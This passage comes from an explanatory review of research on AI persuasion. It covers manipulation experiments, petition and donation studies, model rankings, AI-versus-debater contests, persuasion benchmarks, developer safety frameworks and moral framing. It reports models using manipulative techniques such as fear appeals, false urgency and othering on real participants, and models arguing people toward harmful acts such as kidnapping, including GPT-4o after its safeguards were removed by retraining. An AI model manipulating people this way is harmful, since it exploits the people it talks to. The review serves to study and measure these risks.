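To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and "othering", which means blaming or belittling an outside group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

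The explicitly steered model was only 1 to 3 points ahead on beliefs and petitions and level on donations, and all of these differences could be chance. If manipulation were what moved people, this model should have been clearly more persuasive. A moderate advantage is still possible, because the 95% interval for flipped beliefs runs from about 3 points fewer to 10 points more with explicit steering. In health, explicit steering did make a clear difference, raising flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. But the researchers did not count techniques there, because they had checked their automated judge only on policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the techniques were responsible.

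The researchers also looked at individual techniques. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt produced less belief change than others, while conversations with othering, or with attempts to make people doubt their sources of information, produced more. No technique had a detectable association with behaviour. These results don't show that appeals to fear make a conversation less persuasive, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. An evaluator would have to assign techniques at random to measure their effects.

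The counts of manipulative techniques are uncertain. The automated judge agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases, which people also disagreed about among themselves. Poor measurement tends to hide a real relationship between propensity and efficacy, so the two could be more closely linked than they appear. For now, a developer who knows only that a model uses three times as many manipulative techniques as its predecessor has little basis for forecasting how many more people it will persuade.

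### Whether changed minds lead to action

In the DeepMind study, the petitions and donations were not actually delivered. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the group and submitted the form. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

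Two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. In the first, conversations that argued for a petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used new strategies and some newer models, they raised it by 19.7 points. In the first experiment, people also gave 4.9 points more of a bonus they could have kept to the campaign group. They clicked slightly more in a tedious task that earned money for the group, but this effect depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

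On average, the chatbot increased both support for the petitions and signing. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions that increased support the most also increased signing the most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations come from very few data points. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the correlation of 0.18 across eight with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain. So these results alone don't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

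Of the eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures. Across conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85) but was unrelated to signing. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques was most effective at getting signatures, followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act.

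Hackenburg and colleagues think that the conversations changed some people's attitudes and prompted others, who already agreed, to act. The effects on attitudes were largest among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were largest among people who did. A chatbot may not change the attitude of someone who has always disliked nuclear weapons, but it can still get her to sign. If this is right, a forecast of attitude change will miss much of the influence a chatbot has on people who already agree with it. Signing a petition takes a minute, however, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not extend to harder actions such as getting vaccinated.

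### Models against each other and against people

Chen and colleagues compared models from four companies on two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot and others watched an unrelated video. On the immigration question, another group watched a real campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

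This comparison could help a campaign decide how to spend its money. It does not show that a model argues better than a person would, because the video lasted under a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words per conversation.

Three months later the researchers tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's starting view. The table gives the average effect in percentage points across both issues and both directions of argument. The "plain" instruction was only to persuade, while the "facts" instruction was to rely on information.

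| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Facts instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The models ranked in much the same order on both issues, and their predecessors ranked similarly in August, so the ranking is probably not due to chance. The effect sizes are less certain. Claude's effect of 18.7 points has a standard error of 5.1 points, mostly because the effect varied so much across issues and directions. All four models did better when they argued for the liberal side, but those conversations were with different people, who may have been easier to persuade.

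The instructions given to a model are the biggest problem for a forecaster. Earlier research had found that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. In this study, that instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. Anyone who had tested GPT-5 only with the facts instruction would have ranked it last.

A skilled person who can answer back is harder for AI to beat than a campaign advertisement. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first released a study that tested AI against five kinds of human persuader. These were random members of the public, the best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), the same debaters after coaching, and professional canvassers. Everyone argued by text, and the best could win £1,000. The debaters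 chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.

The AI led the random members of the public by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but these debaters still finished 4.1 points behind it.

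The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 almost instantly. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The design does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since the slower AI differed in other ways too, but it suggests that an AI limited to short messages would do no better than a good debater.

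The researchers also asked canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But canvassers normally work face to face and may lose much of their skill when typing. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

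*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, combined the results of 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no average difference between them (0.02 on a scale much like Cohen's d, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than half the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

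The results behind the near-zero average also varied widely, and sampling error could not account for about 76% of that variation. AI did better than people in some settings and worse in others, so a forecast of "no difference" would have been wrong about many of them. Together, the model, format and topic explained 82% of the differences between studies, and AI did much better in conversations than with single messages. But the researchers fitted five factors to only 12 results, which is likely to produce a good fit whether or not the factors matter. The same analysis found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which few people would believe. It is safer to conclude that results depend heavily on context and that there are not yet enough studies to say exactly how.

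### Tests without human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as letting a chatbot try to recruit volunteers for a terrorist group. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a model tries to persuade rather than whether it succeeds. In the Attempt to Persuade evaluation, one model is told to persuade, a second plays the listener, and a third reads the conversation and decides whether the first made an attempt. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the listener should kidnap people for ransom.

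Every model would argue about harmless topics, and many would also argue for harmful ones. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time on clearly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm. After the researchers retrained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused. Google changed Gemini 2.5 in response to the findings, and the rate at which the new version argued for extreme positions was over 50 percentage points lower.

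Kowal and colleagues argue that attempts to persuade matter even when tests find no effect, because an argument that fails on a few hundred survey-takers might still work on a vulnerable person outside the sample. This is a good reason to measure attempts, particularly for crimes where persuading even one person is unacceptable. But the score doesn't measure how an audience would respond. It counts a clumsy attempt the same as a brilliant one, and the listener is a model whose reactions may not resemble a real person's. Even the rate of attempts can depend on the listener. Akbulut and colleagues found that, under explicit steering, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated listeners and 30.3% of its replies to real people.

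*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuasionBench, which uses evidence from real audiences without running an experiment. The benchmark was built from about 1.57 million pairs of tweets. Both tweets in a pair came from the same company within 45 days of each other and had similar content, but one got more likes. In one set of tasks, a model picks the more popular tweet. In another, it rewrites the less popular tweet to do better, and the rewrite is scored by comparing it with the popular tweet or by having a person or another model judge it.

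Most models were barely better than chance at picking the winner but much better at rewriting, which suggests that a model able to write persuasively can't necessarily forecast persuasion. How much better they were at rewriting is unclear, because Singh and colleagues say in one place that GPT-4o loses 36% of its contests with the best human marketer and in another that the marketer wins 64%.

Likes are also a questionable measure of persuasion. People like what they already agree with, and like counts don't record readers who were put off. The researchers didn't randomly assign tweets to followers, so one version may have done better because it was posted on the day of a big match. They also excluded tweets with fewer than four likes, which removed the worst failures. PersuasionBench can therefore test whether a model can identify what is popular with a company's followers, but it can't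 show whether anyone changed their mind or which readers reacted badly.

### How developers and regulators use the results

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out "critical capability levels", points at which a model's abilities become dangerous enough to need extra precautions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a level for manipulation, a level the company calls exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company uses experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues to test models including Gemini 3 Pro.

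King gives no figure at which a model would cross that line, and the experiments seem unable to supply one. Suppose a new model flips 75% of people's investment choices where the old one flipped 65%. To judge whether that increase could lead to severe harm, the company would have to estimate how many people a fraudster could draw into a conversation, how much real money they would move, and how many would ask a relative first. The experiments measure none of these. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

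The original version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision and said it would address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under that revision, no result from a persuasion experiment would by itself trigger the framework's safeguards. A reasonable argument for the change is that the harm depends heavily on who uses the model and how many people they reach, which a company can observe only after release. The drawback is that the company may then learn about a harmful effect only after it has happened.

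The EU's code of practice, unlike OpenAI's framework, keeps harmful manipulation on its list of risks, but according to Akbulut and colleagues it defines the term mainly by harmful outcomes. No ethics committee would let providers cause participants significant harm to measure it, so they have to run experiments with a few pounds at stake and extrapolate to more serious harm. Each provider also decides for itself which risks are acceptable, so two companies could get the same result and one could release its model while the other held it back.

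## How much people differ in their response

A company that tests a chatbot on a thousand survey-takers and then releases it to millions of people assumes that the millions will respond much as the thousand did. That is reasonable if a message affects most people similarly, or if the thousand have the same mix of people as the millions. Some researchers find that an argument moves nearly every group by about the same amount, while others find that an argument can persuade one kind of reader and have little effect on another.

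### Groups that move in parallel

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with opposing politics mostly respond to the same argument in similar ways, even though their views start far apart. In the randomised trials behind the book, information moved partisans on both sides in the same direction and by roughly the same amount.

Suppose that 70% of people who trust doctors support presumed consent, against 10% of people who don't. If an argument adds 6 points in each group, support rises to 76% and 16%. The gap is still 60 points, so an observer who saw only the final figures might conclude that the argument had no effect. In the earlier example, support instead rose to 86% among people who trust doctors and fell to 6% among the rest. According to *Persuasion in Parallel*, that kind of backfire is rare to nonexistent. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock,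 2016), a dissertation based on 20 survey experiments, made the same case earlier, finding that people change their minds by small amounts whatever their background.

If different kinds of people responded very differently, an experiment's result would depend on who took part. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix tested this in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (2018). They repeated 27 survey experiments, replacing the original nationally representative samples with convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit online. The results matched closely, even though the two kinds of sample were visibly different.

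Coppock and colleagues considered two explanations. Effects might vary little from person to person, or they might vary a lot in ways unrelated to who joins an online panel. They favour the first explanation, because the estimates also matched within subgroups and mostly showed similar effects across them, though they found exceptions. (The country differences in the Google DeepMind study don't settle the question, because the materials differed too.)

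This lets a forecaster test a message on a cheap sample and apply the average effect to everyone. But Coppock and colleagues limit their claim to standard social science survey experiments, which mostly give everyone in a treatment group the same text. These experiments therefore provide less evidence about the effects of a text written to suit one type of reader.

### Arguments that suit some readers

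Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) studied personality rather than politics in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They measured participants' Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Participants gave an opinion on an issue such as gun control, read a short text, and gave their opinion again. The text was either a balanced professional summary of both sides or a factual or emotional exchange from an internet forum.

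The balanced summaries changed opinions most. The researchers then trained a program to predict whether each person's opinion would move a lot in one direction, a lot in the other, or not much. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the cases in each category and wrongly includes fewer others. Adding the personality scores helped mainly with emotional exchanges, where F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56. It rose from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual exchanges and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. Even for emotional exchanges, the share of correct predictions rose only from 53% to 56%, compared with 33% for guessing.

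Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. Their finding that personality improves predictions of belief change doesn't quite show this, because a trait can improve predictions even if high scorers aren't the ones persuaded. The study also had no control group that answered twice without reading anything. Some people answer less consistently than others, and if personality predicts who they are, it will help predict apparent belief change that no argument caused.

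More recently, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages promoting flu vaccination and a smartwatch, with versions for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Participants in China read two versions side by side, said which was more persuasive, and took a personality test. In the first study, people preferred the version that matched their personality in only one of four comparisons, the vaccine message for conscientious people.

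The researchers think the messages were at fault, because GPT-4 had changed their content along with their style. For example, the smartwatch message for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it could do. When the researchers told the model to mention the same features in both versions, nearly every comparison showed a matching effect. In the third study, which covered five other topics, the effects ranged from d = 0.27 to 0.68.

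Those are respectable effects, but they measure which of two messages people preferred, not whether either message changed anyone's view of vaccination. Seeing both versions together also draws attention to a difference that someone reading only one would not notice. Nearly all the participants were graduates, and most were in their twenties.

### What tailoring adds

Xu and colleagues found that some versions of a message appealed to almost everyone. People preferred an outgoing, energetic message about a music festival, whatever their own personality. On average, they preferred it by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations.

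This can make tailoring counterproductive. Suppose the effect of personality matching was as large for the festival as for any other item in the third study, with a gap of 0.68 between the more and less extraverted halves. The less extraverted half would then be about 0.34 below the overall average, and would still prefer the outgoing message by at least 0.3. A system that matched messages to personality would have sent introverts the message they liked less on average.

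Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that messages matched to personality or values can beat generic ones, but also large studies in which microtargeting (using personal data to choose a message for each person) added little to a good generic prompt. In the donation appeals tested in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised messages raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both.

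The cost of a wrong match is easy to overlook. If a matched appeal raises 10 pence more than a generic one and a mismatched appeal raises 10 pence less, a fundraiser who classifies 70% of people correctly gains 4 pence per person on average. At 50% she gains nothing. Those figures are invented, but a forecast of what tailoring will achieve does need an estimate of how often the sender will misjudge the reader. (All this concerns messages tailored in advance. A chatbot can also adjust to what someone says as they talk.)

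### Why both findings can hold

Groups can respond alike on average while the people within them respond very differently. The argument described earlier raises support by 3 points on average, and its individual effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average effect is 3.2 points for women and 2.8 for men, sex accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in effects. If the effects also follow a bell curve, the argument lowers support among about 26% of women and 29% of men. A comparison of men with women would show the two groups moving almost in parallel but would miss the variation within each group, because nobody can observe the individual effects.

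Studies can also miss real differences in how groups respond, which statisticians call interactions, because detecting them takes far more data than detecting an average effect. In the presumed-consent experiment, with 1,000 people in each group, the average effect was 6 points, give or take 4.3. If participants are split into a younger and an older half, the estimate for each half is less precise because it uses fewer people, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines both errors. The margin on the difference is about 8.6 points, twice as wide. If the argument moved younger people by 10 points and older people by 2, the experiment could easily fail to show that age mattered.

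Halving that margin would take four times as many people. The table shows how many participants a two-group experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting each pattern at the usual 5% significance threshold. The overall average effect is d = 0.2 in every row.

| What the experiment has to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| The average effect | 785 |
| An effect of 0.3 in one half of the audience and 0.1 in the other | 3,140 |
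| An effect of 0.25 in one half and 0.15 in the other | 12,560 |
| An effect of 0.38 in one tenth of the audience and 0.18 in the rest | 8,720 |

A study of 1,000 people that finds no difference in response between groups is weak evidence that everyone responds alike. The 27 experiments that Coppock and colleagues repeated included 101,745 responses, or about 3,800 each. An experiment of that size can usually detect a difference of about 0.18 between two halves of an audience, but will often miss one of 0.1. The consistent results across the 27 experiments add to the evidence against large differences between groups, though small ones could remain.

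Small samples also produce false interactions. A researcher who tests 20 irrelevant traits at the 5% threshold should expect one to look statistically significant. This is a good reason to check whether a personality effect replicates with new people and new messages before basing a forecast on it.

### Separating the reader from the argument

A forecaster may want a model that allows for both general appeal and differences between readers. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, borrow one from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam question. In the simplest version, the chance that a reader is persuaded is

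P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

In this formula, *a* is how easily the reader is persuaded, *b* is how difficult the argument is to accept, and *e* is about 2.718. When *a* equals *b*, the chance of persuasion is 50%. Kornilova and colleagues interpret a high *a* as resistance to persuasion when they discuss newspaper editorials, but their formula implies the opposite. The following example uses two readers and two arguments.

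| | Stronger argument (b = 0) | Weaker argument (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive reader (a = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Resistant reader (a = −1) | 27% | 5% |

Both readers are more likely to accept the stronger argument. This version of the model ranks arguments in the same order for everyone, so under it there is no reason to tailor them. Switching to the stronger argument raises the receptive reader's chance of being persuaded by 46 percentage points and the resistant reader's by 22, but it multiplies their odds by the same factor. The two readers therefore move "in parallel" only if we compare odds rather than percentages.

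The second version adds a number for how an argument divides its readers:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × c − b))

The reader's *a* is now more like a position on a spectrum, for example from conservative to liberal. An argument with a *c* of 1 appeals to readers at one end, and an argument with a *c* of −1 appeals to readers at the other. If *b* is 0 for both arguments, the reader at 1 has a 73% chance of accepting the first and a 27% chance of accepting the second, while the reader at −1 has the reverse. In this case, choosing a different argument for each reader works better than giving both the same one.

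Kornilova and colleagues tested the second version on votes in 6,320 online debates and on advocacy emails to 63,795 people. It correctly predicted 62.6% of debate votes, where guessing would get 50%. For the emails, it was right 78.1% of the time about whether people took the requested action, compared with 71.0% for a baseline that used how often they had acted before. Removing *b*, the argument's general appeal, cut these figures to 60.4% and 75.0%, so part of an argument's success was common to all readers. But the readers' estimated positions in the debates also matched their declared politics, which the model had not been given.

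The model needs a history for each reader, so the researchers used only people who had voted on at least 10 debates or received at least 15 emails. The model can estimate *b* and *c* for a new argument from features of the text, but it can't estimate *a* for a reader without a history. To predict how a new audience will respond, a forecaster would have to assume how *a* is distributed. If she assumed that half the audience resembled the receptive reader in the table and half the resistant one, she would predict that the stronger argument persuades 50% of them.

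The model also predicts people's responses rather than the email's effect on them, so someone who would have written to her senator without any email still counts as persuaded. To predict the effect, the researchers would need similar records for people who did not receive the email.

### Estimating effects for individuals

In the study of electricity and hot-water use in Beijing dormitories, Li and colleagues tried to estimate an effect for each student. They trained several models to predict how much a student would use under each type of message, based on what they knew about her beforehand, and took the difference between two predictions as the estimated effect. Compared with plain text feedback, personalised suggestions were predicted to reduce use for 76.7% of students, and feedback presented as an image for 55.2%. The students with the largest predicted reductions cared more about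 the environment and had more money to live on.

A predicted effect is an estimate of the average effect among similar people. Two students with the same characteristics get the same prediction, even if one followed the advice and the other ignored it. The predictions therefore don't show that the advice made the other 23.3% use more. The comparison group also received weekly feedback, so the predictions can't be used to estimate how these students would have behaved with no messages.

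The sample is very small for this purpose. After exclusions, 169 students remained for electricity and 166 for hot water, across three groups. In a comparison of two groups of about 56 students each, without adjustment for earlier use, the advice's effect would have to differ by one standard deviation between two halves of the students for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for earlier use helps, but a model fitted to so few people will still fit a good deal of noise.

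Li and colleagues also grouped students by how their use changed over the five weeks, and called those whose use stayed above its starting level "adverse responders". For electricity, these made up 6.5% of the personalised group, 13.0% of the image group and 16.3% of the text group. That is probably about three students in the first group and seven in the last. Any of them might have used more because the weather turned cold, and might have used even more without the advice.

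Researchers can check such predictions for groups but not for individuals. They could use the model to identify the kind of student predicted to benefit most, then randomly assign new students of that kind to personalised advice or plain feedback. If the advice saves no more electricity among them than among other students, the predicted differences are not real.

### Rare and severe reactions

All the methods so far look for differences common enough to affect an average. They can miss rare but serious reactions, such as when a chatbot's argument sends a few people into a crisis or convinces them to give away their savings. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 people reacts this way, the trial can rule out only rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because at a true rate of 0.3% there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. In an audience of a million, that rate would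 mean 3,000 people.

The true rate may well be zero. But if it is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of trials this size will have no cases, and a company would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Such reactions barely change the average. If 0.3% of people lower their ratings by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the average drops by 0.15 points. In the earlier example, where 1,000 people in each group rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after, the margin of error on the average effect was about 1.1 points, so a drop of 0.15 would be too small to detect.

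Some people have a crisis in any given month, so finding a case does not prove that the chatbot caused it. If 2 in 1,000 people would have a crisis that month anyway and the chatbot doubles the rate, a trial would need about 11,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to react badly. Xu and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder. Li and colleagues had a researcher check every personalised suggestion for safety before it went out. The 0.3% limit applies only to people and messages like those in the trial, whereas a product on general release reaches people with psychiatric disorders and may send messages that nobody has checked.

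Drug regulators face the same problem, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a medicine. An AI company could do something similar by looking for signs of severe distress in conversations, inviting complaints and investigating the worst cases. With a million users, a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 cases, enough for the company to tell whether they involve similar topics or types of user. The company would also see what happens after months of use, which a ten-minute experiment cannot show.

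Complaints alone can't show whether the chatbot caused a reaction, or how common the reaction is, since most people never complain. A company can partly solve this by choosing at random who gets an update first. With 500,000 people on each version, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise in a reaction from its usual rate of 2 in 1,000 to 2.25 in 1,000. This works only for reactions the company can observe. If someone empties a savings account after a conversation, the company will have no record of it unless that person or a relative reports it.

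## What morally framed output does to moral judgment

People disagree about which moral considerations matter, so a moral argument may divide an audience more than a practical one does. A forecaster who knew which considerations mattered to each reader might be able to predict who would accept the argument and who would reject it.

### Arguing in the audience's moral terms

Moral foundations theory tries to describe the concerns people consider relevant to right and wrong. Its developers based it on surveys that asked thousands of people about those concerns. Of its five foundations, care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on the other three.

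Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* that some critics doubt that the theory's standard questionnaire measures what it is meant to, or that its scores are comparable between populations. A forecaster can tolerate some of this doubt, because she needs scores that predict which arguments people will accept, whether or not the mind really has five foundations.

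People rarely argue in their opponents' moral terms unless someone tells them to. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 liberals to write a short argument that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. Of these arguments, 74% appealed to care or fairness and only 9% to loyalty, authority or sanctity. In addition, 34% of all the arguments contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. In later experiments on issues such as health care and military spending, arguments that used the audience's own values were typically more persuasive. Feinberg and Willer think this is because readers came to see the position as closer to what they already believed.

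Early evidence for reframing was uneven. Feinberg and Willer describe one experiment in which appeals to loyalty, authority and sanctity made conservatives more likely to recycle, with effects that lasted 14 weeks. In another, moral framing worked only on conservatives, and not every time. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 paper by Wolsko and colleagues on framing environmental appeals in conservative terms. In two studies, such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions. The environment may be an unusually hard topic, since most people have heard the arguments many times. Even so, the range of effects forecast for a new reframed appeal should include zero.

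In experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, moral arguments about new technologies persuaded people, but also made them treat the technology as a matter of right and wrong and less willing to compromise over it. Arguments about cost and efficiency also persuaded people, but made the technology seem less of a moral issue. An evaluation that records only support could therefore rate two arguments for presumed consent as equal because each raised support by 6 points, even if one left its audience much less willing to compromise.

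Language models can reframe an argument on request. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Simmons told models from the GPT-3 era to write as a liberal or a conservative and counted their moral words. The vocabulary shifted in the expected direction in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the 11 exceptions were tiny. Models also use a lot of moral language without being asked to take a side. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an analysis by Carrasco-Farre in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus contained more moral language than arguments by people. Models may give some moral foundations more attention than others. When Oliver and colleagues asked six models to rate short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 to 4, the ratings averaged 2.86 for violations of fairness and 1.50 for violations of loyalty.

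None of this shows how readers react. Carrasco-Farre's analysis does not establish that moral language made the model persuasive, though it is sometimes read that way, because texts with more moral language may differ in many other ways. A proper test would randomly assign liberal and conservative readers to AI-written arguments for the same policy, some in care terms, some in loyalty terms and some with no moral language.

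*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people notice as morally relevant. It examined the moral vocabulary of group discussions that included an AI teammate. Words about care made up 8.25% of the total when the AI was contrarian, 7.25% when it was supportive and 7.84% in the control condition. The paper suggests that contrarian AI may broaden moral reasoning, but the overall effect of condition was not statistically significant. More talk about care also hardly broadens moral reasoning when care already dominates. Word counts are a crude measure of moral sensitivity too, since a person can notice a family's grief without mentioning it.

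### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people may not respond to the reasons in a moral argument, at least when the question is hard and someone offers an answer. Reframing assumes that people do respond to those reasons.

Participants considered the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Before judging whether pushing him was right, each participant read one piece of advice either to push the man or to leave him alone. Some versions included a few sentences of argument and others didn't. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", though ChatGPT had written all of it in December 2022. The table shows what share of the 1,269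 participants thought it right to push.

| Source of the advice | Told to push | Told not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

These effects are much larger than those in most persuasion experiments, and adding an argument did not detectably increase them. For ChatGPT, the effect of the advice was 11 points smaller with an argument than without one. The rough 95% interval runs from 24 points smaller to 3 points larger, so the argument could have weakened the effect but is unlikely to have strengthened it much.

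Participants noticed the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with reasons (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29). They gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91), yet its advice had about the same influence. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same words more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues infer that people take any advice that lets them escape a painful choice and justify following it afterwards, by judging the advice plausible if they can't credit ChatGPT with moral authority.

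That explanation fits the figures. But participants gave these ratings after making their judgments, and people who chose to follow a chatbot may differ from those who chose to follow a moral advisor. A safer conclusion is that neither the rated plausibility of the advice nor the rated authority of its source would have helped forecast its effect.

The experiment measured a judgment about one case and had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from their own view. It also can't show precisely how the effects varied between people. By the bounds described earlier, between 43% and 70% of people would have agreed with ChatGPT's reasoned advice whichever way it went, and between 0% and 27% would have disagreed with it either way.

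The footbridge is also a strange situation, and participants read a transcript instead of talking to a model. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found AI advice equally persuasive. When participants interacted with a working model, its earlier performance made no difference to its influence. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The researchers suggest that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. According to a database summary of *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a 2026 study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants also trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved their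 judgments towards the AI's advice.

This contrasts with the political conversations described earlier, in which the AI persuaded people more when it made more checkable claims. One possible reason is that a dilemma already states all the facts. People judging the footbridge dilemma already know that either one man or five will die, so they may have less to learn from a chatbot than someone unsure about the minimum wage does.

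### Separating rules from outcomes

A person may follow advice about one case without changing their moral principles. To find out whether principles change, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Participants respond to ten dilemmas in which a harmful act produces a better overall outcome, and ten in which a similar act does too little good to justify the harm. For example, killing one man might save five lives in the first kind, but only spare five people a minor injury in the second.

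The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. If she does not, she follows the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise accepts the harm. When the harm isn't worth it, outcomes and the rule both tell her to reject it, so she rejects it with probability U + (1 − U) × D. When the harm does more good, only the rule tells her to reject it, so the probability is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting one from the other gives the first formula, and rearranging gives the second:

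U = share rejected when the harm isn't worth it − share rejected when it does more good

D = share rejected when the harm does more good ÷ (1 − U)

The figures below are invented.

| | Rejected when it does more good | Rejected when it isn't worth it | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Anna, after an outcome-based model | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
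| Anna, after a rule-based model | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

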